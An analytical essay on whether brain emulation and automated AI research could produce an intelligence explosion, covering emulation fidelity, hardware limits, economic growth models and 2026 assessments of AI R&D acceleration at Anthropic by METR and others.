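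Models also leave out most neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond, often over wide areas and for minutes or hours. Neuromodulators are partly why an animal behaves differently when it is hungry, frightened or asleep, even though its wiring is much the same. Some influence which connections change after a reward. The worm makes over 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors, but no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides. Shiu's model treats neurons that release dopamine as if they simply excited their neighbours. Researchers have sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, so they could not yet check a more realistic model against a living brain in any detail.

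Writing for Asimov Press, Schons says he thinks an emulation must include the wiring, accurate neural activity, certain non-neuronal cells, hormones and similar signals, and plasticity. No existing model has them all. Plasticity matters most for the singularity. An emulated engineer with fixed connections might remember her training and answer questions about it, but she would lose each new fact soon after she stopped thinking about it. She could keep notes, as people with severe amnesia do, and current AI systems do a lot of work even though their weights stay fixed between rounds of training. But she would struggle to learn a new job in Hanson's economy, or to spend years on the research that Chalmers hopes emulations would do.

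Small animals offer a good test of whether an emulation works. A male fruit fly remembers being rejected by a female and changes his behaviour afterwards. If an emulated male did the same without being trained to, that would be much better evidence than a virtual fly that can walk.

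## Whether speed, copies and editing make a human mind more than human

Suppose researchers solve these problems and get one emulated engineer working normally. She can learn, and she is as intelligent as the woman whose brain they scanned. Better scanning won't make her more intelligent, but her operators can run her faster, copy her, or alter how her brain works, which nobody can do with a living person. Whether any of this would make her more intelligent than every human depends partly on what counts as intelligence and how much hardware she needs.

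### Faster, more numerous or better

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do work that other animals cannot.

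A fast emulation is Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence. In the passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes from the book, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The sums are about right, since a four-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed contains four and a half years of thinking. (Bostrom also has the emulation watch a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. From a height of one metre, it would land after about 75 minutes.)

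Chalmers assumes instead that speed and intelligence are independent, so the fast engineer is no more intelligent than the original. If speed does count as intelligence, brain emulation could produce greater-than-human intelligence without any other technology, because the first emulation would become more than human as soon as somebody moved it to a fast enough computer. On Chalmers's assumption, that computer would be running an ordinary engineer who gets through a great deal of work. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint that Bostrom's book hardly discusses what intelligence is and uses three different conceptions of it.

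Yet anyone who measures intelligence by behaviour, as Chalmers does, will find it hard to separate from speed, because most real tasks have a deadline. If a leading mathematician has a week to solve a problem, an emulated maths teacher running at 10,000 times human speed has 192 years. The teacher could learn the whole field and try every approach in it. She might well beat the mathematician, though she probably wouldn't without the deadline. It is unclear how a human brain would cope with 192 years of memories. In an extract from his book in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom is unsure whether people fill their long-term memory even in an ordinary lifetime.

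In practice, an ordinary mind can't match a better one just by thinking for longer. With enough speed, a person with a pencil and unlimited paper could in principle work through any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one. But somebody would have to write that program first, and the method is far too slow. An emulation that ran at a million times human speed, and took one second of its own time over each step, would do a million steps a second, while a single AI chip does tens of trillions.

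Bostrom thinks that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually create the others. The fast engineer might spend centuries of her own time on AI research and build a quality superintelligence. Chalmers similarly thinks emulations could speed up the search for an extendible method. This route is plausible, but it assumes that human minds can find such a method given enough time, and that they don't have to keep waiting for the outside world.

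### Waiting for the laboratory

Suppose that a research project takes ten years. Its staff spend seven of them thinking, reading and writing, and three waiting for cells to grow, materials to age or equipment to arrive. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the seven years shrink to 0.7, but the other three don't change. The project takes 3.7 years, which is only 2.7 times faster than before. With unlimited speed it would still take three years, or 3.3 times faster. In general, if f is the fraction of the project that is fixed and thinking becomes s times faster:

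overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

| Speed of thinking | 30% of the project fixed | 1% of the project fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 times faster | 9.2 times faster |
| 100 times | 3.3 times faster | 50 times faster |
| 10,000 times | 3.3 times faster | 99 times faster |
| Unlimited | 3.3 times faster | 100 times faster |

The right-hand column might suit pure mathematics or some kinds of programming, where speed would help nearly as much as its advocates hope. In his essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which is separate from the later book of the same title, Bostrom called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If he is right about the past, most fields resemble the right-hand column. But once minds run 100 times faster, brain power may stop being the limit, and a part of the work that once took a small share of the time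 can take nearly all of it.

Fast thinkers would presumably reorganise their work to wait less. If the staff of the ten-year project used their extra thinking time to plan better experiments and so halved the three years in the laboratory, unlimited thinking speed would make the project 6.7 times faster instead of 3.3. They might also replace some experiments with computer models where the models are good enough. AI researchers would still have to wait for training runs.

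An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would experience three years of laboratory work as a wait of 30,000 years. Her operators would have to pause her or slow her down, or she would have to find something else to do.

### A thousand copies of one engineer

The operators can also choose whom to copy. A company could copy its best engineer a thousand times instead of hiring a thousand engineers, some of whom would be less able. This would raise the average ability of its engineers a good deal but not the maximum, because no copy is more able than the original.

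Copies also start with whatever the original had learned. If she spends two years learning chip design and her operators then make 999 copies, they save 1,998 years of study. After that, the copies have to learn from one another by talking and reading, as people do. Bostrom expects some digital minds to swap memories like files, but he notes that this requires a common format and would not be possible among the first emulations. The copies' brains would start to diverge as soon as they did different things, and nobody would know which of a billion altered synapses held a particular fact.

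Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copies could achieve far more if they didn't mind being deleted. He calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Its operators would save each emulation regularly and find the moment when she worked best, perhaps mid-morning after a good night's sleep. For each short job, they would start a new copy from that moment and delete her when she finished. For longer jobs, a copy would first learn what the job required, and the operators would then save her again and start new copies from that point.

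Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. That seems reasonable. A week has 168 hours, so replacing a 40-hour week with continuous work would multiply output by 4.2, before any gain from being fresh and undistracted. The operators would also need no more hardware than for one ordinary emulation. But this gain comes only once, and it would be smaller for work that depends on developing ideas over months.

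A superorganism would also have an advantage in trust. Copies of the same saved state start with the same motives, so the operators could test one of them exhaustively, in staged situations if necessary, and know what the rest were like. If each copy agreed to be deleted before her experiences changed her values, any number of them could go on pursuing the same aims without contracts, managers or police. Human organisations spend a lot of effort getting people to work towards the same goal. Shulman's most extreme example is a war between two countries, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would consider that loss a disaster, but a superorganism might be willing to strike because it could replace its dead from saved copies once it had built new hardware.

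Some people might accept deletion because they believe they would survive as another copy. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. People who don't expect to survive might still accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of death, especially if another copy would carry on their projects. As in Hanson's economy, a few willing people would be enough.

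None of this settles whether a group of copies would be more intelligent than any human. The definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* requires a group whose performance across many very general fields "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Companies and academic fields are arguably cognitive systems already, so the copies would have to do much better than a large company or the world's scientists, not just one clever person.

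*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind should usually do at least as well as a comparable group of slower ones. One person thinking ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would save only a little time. The guide notes an exception for groups whose members bring different knowledge and approaches, but copies of one engineer would lack that variety at first.

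In the discussion below the guide, a reader pointed out that there are now perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day, but not a thousand Mozarts. He thought science had the same problem, because scientists can read only a tiny share of each other's work. Others replied that earlier generations had made the easier discoveries. One of them, who had experimented on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last.

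A superorganism of copies that think alike and trust each other could escape much of the problem if science is held back mostly by poor organisation, but not if the remaining discoveries are simply harder. Even well-organised copies might also miss the one idea that a more gifted person would have had.

### How many emulations the world's chips could run

Talk of thousands or millions of copies assumes that there is hardware to run them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modelling one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. They considered both a simple model, which treats each neuron as a point, and a more detailed one, which divides it into five compartments. If a human neuron takes the same, the brain's 86 billion neurons need up to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at normal speed, and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. (A petabyte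 is a million gigabytes.)

The figure for operations seems to leave out most of the work at the synapses. If a brain has 170 trillion synapses and the program updates each one 10,000 times a second, using eight operations per update, the program needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is between Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for levels 4 and 5. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit for AI hardware, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the dense arithmetic that AI models use, but only about 6.7 × 10¹³ on the scattered calculations of a brain model. At that rate, one emulation would need about 200,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone, and several million to fetch the data for every synapse at every step.

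If a typical neuron fires about once a second, nearly all of this work would be wasted, because at almost every step no signal reaches a given synapse. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives might need 100 operations a second per synapse instead of 80,000. The arithmetic for the whole brain would then need 5,000 to 6,000 H100s, and memory would become the tighter limit. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need 16,000 to 32,000 of them just to store its connections.

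These figures are for a brain that can't learn. Learning requires a record of each synapse's recent activity, which might double the memory. And 30 kilobytes per neuron is enough for only about 2,000 synapses at 16 bytes each, whereas a human neuron has 3,000 to 6,000 by some estimates. Leaving out the weakest connections might save memory, but nobody knows how many a working brain could lose.

In 2025 the forecasting project AI 2027 expected the world to have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. The table shows how many emulations that would support at normal human speed:

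| Assumption | H100s per emulation | Emulations on all the world's AI chips | Emulations on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low memory estimate, no learning | 16,000 | 2,500 | 25 |
| High memory estimate, no learning | 32,000 | 1,250 | 12 |
| High estimate, doubled for learning | 64,000 | 625 | 6 |
| The same, with three times as many synapses | 192,000 | 208 | 2 |

Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 9,000 of them could store what takes 32,000 H100s. That improves the numbers in the table somewhat, but not by a factor of a thousand. If an H100 costs two dollars an hour to rent, an emulation that needs 32,000 of them costs $64,000 an hour. Hanson's economy of copies would need far cheaper hardware before an emulated lawyer could undercut a living one.

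Speed is limited too. In the example with 32,000 chips, each chip simulates about 2.7 million neurons. With the more detailed neuron model, a chip takes about 16 millionths of a second to compute one step, which represents 100 millionths of a second in the brain, so the emulation could run at about six times human speed at best. A simpler neuron model would raise this limit, as would spreading the brain over more chips, though that would leave fewer for other emulations. These estimates assume that the chips work at full efficiency. The Fudan team's much simpler model ran far slower than a real brain.

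Adding chips also stops helping eventually, because the chips have to exchange data about which neurons have fired. A signal takes roughly a millisecond to pass between neurons, so the chips have to exchange data about once per millisecond of brain time. At 1,000 times human speed, that is once every millionth of a second, about as long as one message takes to travel between machines in a data centre. At 10,000 times, they would have a tenth of that, in which light travels 30 metres, less than the length of a building with tens of thousands of chips. Transistors switch about ten million times as often as neurons can fire, but each chip has to simulate millions of neurons. Bostrom's emulation, which could write a thesis in an afternoon, would need a much more compact computer.

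Someone with a working human emulation today could probably run a few dozen copies at most, at a few times human speed, unless they took over a large share of the world's AI hardware. A few dozen excellent engineers would be useful to a chip company, but they would not be a superintelligence of any kind. This will change if hardware keeps getting cheaper, but more memory alone would not be enough, because processing power would still limit 1 per cent of the world's chips to about 70 or 80 emulations at normal speed. With a thousand times as much memory and processing power, and fast enough links between the chips, the same share could run thousands, and Shulman's superorganisms would become practical.

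### Changing the mind itself

Speed and copying don't change the engineer's abilities. To make her more intelligent in Chalmers's sense, her operators have to change how she thinks. The extract in AI Impacts gives the examples of adding neurons to a particular area of the cortex and making neurons there easier or harder to excite. The operators could also change how much each experience strengthens or weakens a synapse, or imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes, as Shulman suggests.

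Some of these changes may be worth trying because biological limits kept evolution from making them. A larger brain needs a larger skull and more food. Signals also take longer to cross it, because nerve fibres carry them at no more than about 120 metres a second. Bostrom calculates that a brain can be no larger than about a tenth of a cubic metre, a ball some 60 centimetres across, if a signal has to cross it and return within a hundredth of a second. With the same time limit, an electronic brain could be the size of a dwarf planet. People can also keep only four or five things in mind at once, and a mind that could hold twenty might see connections that people have to work out on paper.

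Size is clearly not enough, though. Human brains are about three and a half times as large as chimpanzee brains, but sperm whale brains are five times as large as ours. Chalmers expects brain-based systems to fall behind other designs eventually, partly because the brain's basic layout may limit what it can do. He is writing about living brains with artificial parts, but an emulation would start with the same layout.

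Experiments on an emulation would be much quicker to interpret than experiments on biological people. Drug trials need many patients because the differences between people can hide a small effect. The operators of an emulation could save its state, start two copies from it, edit one and give both the same task. Almost any consistent difference between the copies would come from the edit. If the edited copy got worse, the operators could go back to the saved state and try something else within minutes. They would also never have to wait for a volunteer, but they would be creating and deleting many damaged people.

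The number of trials they could run would still depend on hardware. Suppose that one edit in a hundred makes her 1 per cent better at her work, that each edit takes a month to test properly, and that the gains multiply. Doubling her ability would take 70 successful edits, or about 7,000 trials. A dozen emulations running at human speed would need about 49 years to complete them, while 1,250 would need about six months if the operators could test the edits separately and combine the successful ones afterwards. Nobody knows the real success rate, and the gains might well stop long before her ability doubled.

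Shulman himself thinks that most alterations would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Brains seem to depend on a balance among many settings. Neurons that are too easy to excite can cause epileptic seizures. Synapses that change faster may also lose what they have stored, so the engineer might learn a new programming language in a day and forget her old ones. Extra neurons do nothing until they are connected, and a scan of an adult brain doesn't show how to connect them. The operators could try growing a larger brain from infancy. But they would need a good model of how brains develop, and even at six times human speed the child would take more than three years to reach the age of twenty.

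A less obvious danger is that an edit could expose errors in how the emulation was built. Circuits with different settings can produce the same activity, so a model with some wrong settings might still behave like the engineer in every situation its builders had tested. An edit puts the model in a situation that no real brain has been in, where those wrong settings could start to affect its behaviour. The operators wouldn't need the edited engineer to resemble a real brain, only to think better, but they couldn't rely on findings from living brains to predict what an edit would do.

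Education may be the safest kind of editing, since it changes a brain through its own ways of learning. Shulman imagines giving thousands or millions of copies different training, then starting the next round from the ones that perform best. This requires no understanding of synapses. Enough rounds might produce a better engineer than any who has lived, though perhaps not one who could do anything a human brain cannot learn to do. The results might suit only that engineer's mind, which is why Shulman thinks large groups of copies would benefit most from them.

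In both education and direct editing, the operators would select for whatever they could measure. They could test in an hour whether an edited engineer remembers more digits, but they might need years to find out whether her judgement is still sound or whether she still wants the same things. Shulman warns that competition could push people to adopt changes that raised productivity but also increased the risk of insanity or altered values. Tests would be most reliable in fields such as mathematics and chip design, where people can check an answer they could not have found themselves.

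## Whether gains in intelligence compound

Doubling an emulated engineer's ability would produce a much better engineer, but not yet an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner, whether in emulations or in an AI system that works on its own software. The proportionality thesis makes a claim of this kind about intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. Economists have a version that uses measurable quantities, such as the number of researchers, the number of chips and the computing power a task requires.

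### The condition for an explosion

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the quality of AI software, so that S doubles when developers can get the same result with half the computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

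The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. A lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and a higher λ means that they make one another more productive. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of constant size progresses half as fast each time the software doubles in quality.

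While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose that AI systems do all of it instead, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives:

growth rate of S = c × S^λ × S^(−β) = c × S^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, even without new chips or people. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows but never quite stops. The condition for an explosion is therefore λ/β > 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

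Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before:

| λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | About 70 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | About 242 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the first row, all later doublings would occur within the following two years, and S would become infinite after 93 months.

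Physical limits rule that out, and the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out another reason it won't happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that growth cannot reach infinity on a definite date unless the "generation time", the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. In the example, the eleventh doubling would last three months, about as long as it now takes to train a new leading model. After that, the doublings could keep getting shorter only if training did too, or if each new model brought several doublings at once. In the second case, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would stay finite at every date. Ord thinks that people have neglected this kind of growth, and that infinite growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

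The starting pace matters as much as the condition, because AI progress can be fast even if it does not run away. If the first doubling took three months instead of 12, the process with λ at 0.8 would finish ten doublings in about 60 months. That is sooner than the "explosive" process in the first row, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum in which returns to research effort are only 0.7. In that calculation, fully automating AI research still produced 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year, with no additional computing power.

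Even people who expect an intelligence explosion often expect it to end fairly soon. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that an explosion from software alone would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

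### The same test for emulated researchers

If emulated researchers make emulation software more efficient, the same chips can run more of them, and L rises with S as before. But an emulation has to keep whatever detail the person's thinking depends on, so these efficiency gains will eventually run out. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example from AI. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses 50 per cent of what a chip can do, programmers can at most double its efficiency. For emulations, the memory needed to store the connections between neurons would set a similar limit.

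Emulated researchers could instead work on trained AI systems, where there is more to gain. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years. But better AI software would not create more emulations. The gains would compound only once the AI systems joined the research, and from then on the process would no longer depend on emulated brains. A workforce of copies of one person would also probably have a lower λ, because the copies would share blind spots.

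### How fast ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder came largely from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". They found that, in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, research teams of constant size make slower proportional progress over time. In the model, this means β is above zero. But an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ, so one is still possible even if ideas get harder to find.

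By the paper's figures, each doubling of chip capacity took only around 15 per cent more research than the last. With λ at 1, that makes β about 0.2 and the returns to research effort about 5. If chip designers had been programs running on the chips they designed, and had needed no other inputs, these returns would have been more than enough for an explosion.

For AI software the figure is much closer to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes both staff and the computing power they use. They assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. Efficiency has tripled each year too, according to the estimate they rely on, which makes the returns exactly 1. They also list other published estimates, and with the same assumption about effort these imply quite different returns:

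| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied returns to research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, leading models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

A return of 0.8 would mean slowing progress, and a return of 2.1 would mean a fast intelligence explosion. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, but the two broadest are both above 1. Most of the estimates also cover years when people did nearly all the research. They can help predict what happens after automation only if a more capable AI system is equivalent to some number of extra researchers, and nobody knows what that number is.

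A 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho included software among its case studies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Erdil's group and, in later work, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson agree that software research would not accelerate if the workforce stayed fixed. The disagreement is over what happens when the software itself does the research. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that the evidence suggests the feedback could then overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips.

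### Whether experiments would hold it back

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and unreleased models. Even if AI systems did all of a company's thinking, a million of them might have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

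The model can include this by treating research effort as L^a × E^(1−a), where E is the computing power available for experiments and a is the share of the work that depends on labour. If E stays fixed while L rises with S, the condition for an explosion becomes a × λ/β > 1. In a well-run company, a should be roughly labour's share of research spending. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If a is one third, the returns to research effort (λ/β) would have to exceed 3, which is more than any estimate in the table.

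But better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson considered both the computing power that experiments need and the months that training takes, and thought there were possible ways around both limits. If an experiment needs half the computing power after each doubling of software quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. E then effectively rises with S, and the condition goes back to λ/β > 1. This saving depends heavily on what researchers have to test. If they can learn what they need from models of a given ability, each test needs less computing power as algorithms improve. If they have to test new ideas at the full size of the latest model, each test uses the same large block of chips, however good the algorithms are.

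There is some evidence for the second possibility. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with a simple formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training:

AI capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

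If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A from 100 to 1,000 does not raise it further without more chips. In that case, a burst of automated research would soon run out of ideas it could use. But Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have ever more computing power. Researchers with a fixed supply of computing power might look for different algorithms.

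Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, both also among Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how easily staff and computing power can replace each other from how AI companies shifted spending between them as relative prices changed. Their results were inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill concluded that the existing data are too weak and that targeted experiments would help most. A company could, for example, give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the approach and preferred to study what stops AI from doing the whole job now, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to learn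 continually.

A related objection concerns λ. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI systems will become central to AI development, but that loss and repetition will increase as companies add agents and computing power, so long-run progress will be closer to linear than exponential. If a company runs a million agents and most of them try the same few ideas, λ could be well below the value for human teams. This is plausible for today's agents, though research could also improve how agents coordinate.

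AI companies can also add more chips. Better AI systems bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and these make the next systems better. In the fuller model of Cunningham and colleagues, an acceleration can sustain itself if the strengths of the software loop and these economic loops add up to more than 1. For example, a strength of 0.7 for software and 0.4 for the slower economic loops would be enough together, though neither would be enough alone.

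### Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics offer a check that does not rely on AI companies. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus asked what those statistics should show if growth were about to accelerate sharply. If computers and software can replace almost any worker, owners of capital should receive a rising share of national income, eventually nearly all of it. Computers and software should also make up a growing share of capital, the stock of capital should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should speed up. Consumers should spend a growing share of their money on information goods as those goods get cheaper.

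Most of the tests failed. For example, productivity growth was not speeding up. Capital's share of income had been rising, but so slowly that it would take many decades to reach the level his model required. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The economic evidence has not changed much in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues write that AI's measured contribution to output remains small compared with its measured abilities. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

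Nordhaus's tests would detect a singularity that arose across the whole economy, as in Hanson's scenario, but they would be slow to detect a sudden one that began inside a few AI companies. People have to look at the companies themselves for early signs of a sudden singularity.

### How much research AI already does

Much of the evidence from inside AI companies is self-reported, including everything in this table:

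| Company | What it reported in 2026 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80% of the code added to its codebase in May | Code is only part of research, and people decided what to build |
| Anthropic | On its R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" under 1% of AI research work in February and 26% in August | People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
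| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on its index of self-improvement ability, and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% | OpenAI has not published the full tasks or how it combines the scores |
| OpenAI | By September it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days | People set the priorities, and had to step in on over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours |

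In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that AI was speeding up the company's work but that fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Marcus's reply, *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, said that Anthropic had shown only "faster coding" under human control, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. His description fitted much of the evidence at the time. The index for August is harder to dismiss in this way because it covers who leads the research as well as who writes the code. But it still measures AI's share of the work, and a company could automate a quarter of its work without making faster progress if the remaining three-quarters limited the pace.

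Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese guide to recursive self-improvement, proposes the stricter test of whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. The closest experiment it describes is AIDE², in which an AI agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code without human help. It produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks the agent had not seen. Nobody has shown that the improved agent was better than the original at improving a further agent. The experiment therefore demonstrates self-improvement in a limited setting, but not compounding.

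### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic's formal threshold for dramatic acceleration is AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and in September it reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR, an outside research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, then spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal figures and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

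METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

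METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR thought that other causes had probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025.

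The estimated acceleration depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord reached about 1.4 by a different method. He pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that scores rise less steeply without that jump.

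Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the test scores were open to this reading but said they were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. METR suggests that the comparison with other companies may look weaker because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. METR also acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow during its baseline period, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

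Outsiders had some reason to miss the acceleration. In September the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, because, as he read the results, OpenAI's models had made no progress on the company's tests of real research tasks. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably see one jump and no change in the underlying rate. METR's higher figure depends on three internal models that Anthropic had not released, so METR's report is more informative than the public record but harder to check.

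Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster (post quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains from a reputation for rapid progress. However, the finding contradicted what Anthropic had said about its own threshold.

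In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures behind the August report, while the public version gave "less than a factor of 2". Both are true, but they give rather different impressions. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects of its next models.

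### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A twofold speed-up does not by itself amount to an explosion, because it may happen only once. If every researcher received a much better tool that never improved further, progress would speed up and then continue at the new pace, or slow down again as ideas got harder to find. For gains to compound, each improvement in the AI has to increase research effort enough to produce the next, harder improvement.

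In September, before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough calculation of whether this is happening. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. If the returns to research effort are 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last. So AI that is 4.5 points better has to double research effort to keep progress steady, which is about 15 per cent more effort for each point.

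To see how much effort each point adds, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI seemed to add little or nothing to engineers' productivity. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, but meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. They also think the engineers probably overstated their gains. They conclude that progress was not yet sustaining itself over that period, though the effect of each point was probably growing.

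This conclusion depends heavily on the returns being 1. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, which is one estimate in their paper, the returns are about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 per cent a point, so the reported 9 per cent would be enough. If the returns are 0.8, the required gain rises to about 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough, and it seems too rough to show whether AI companies' gains are large enough.

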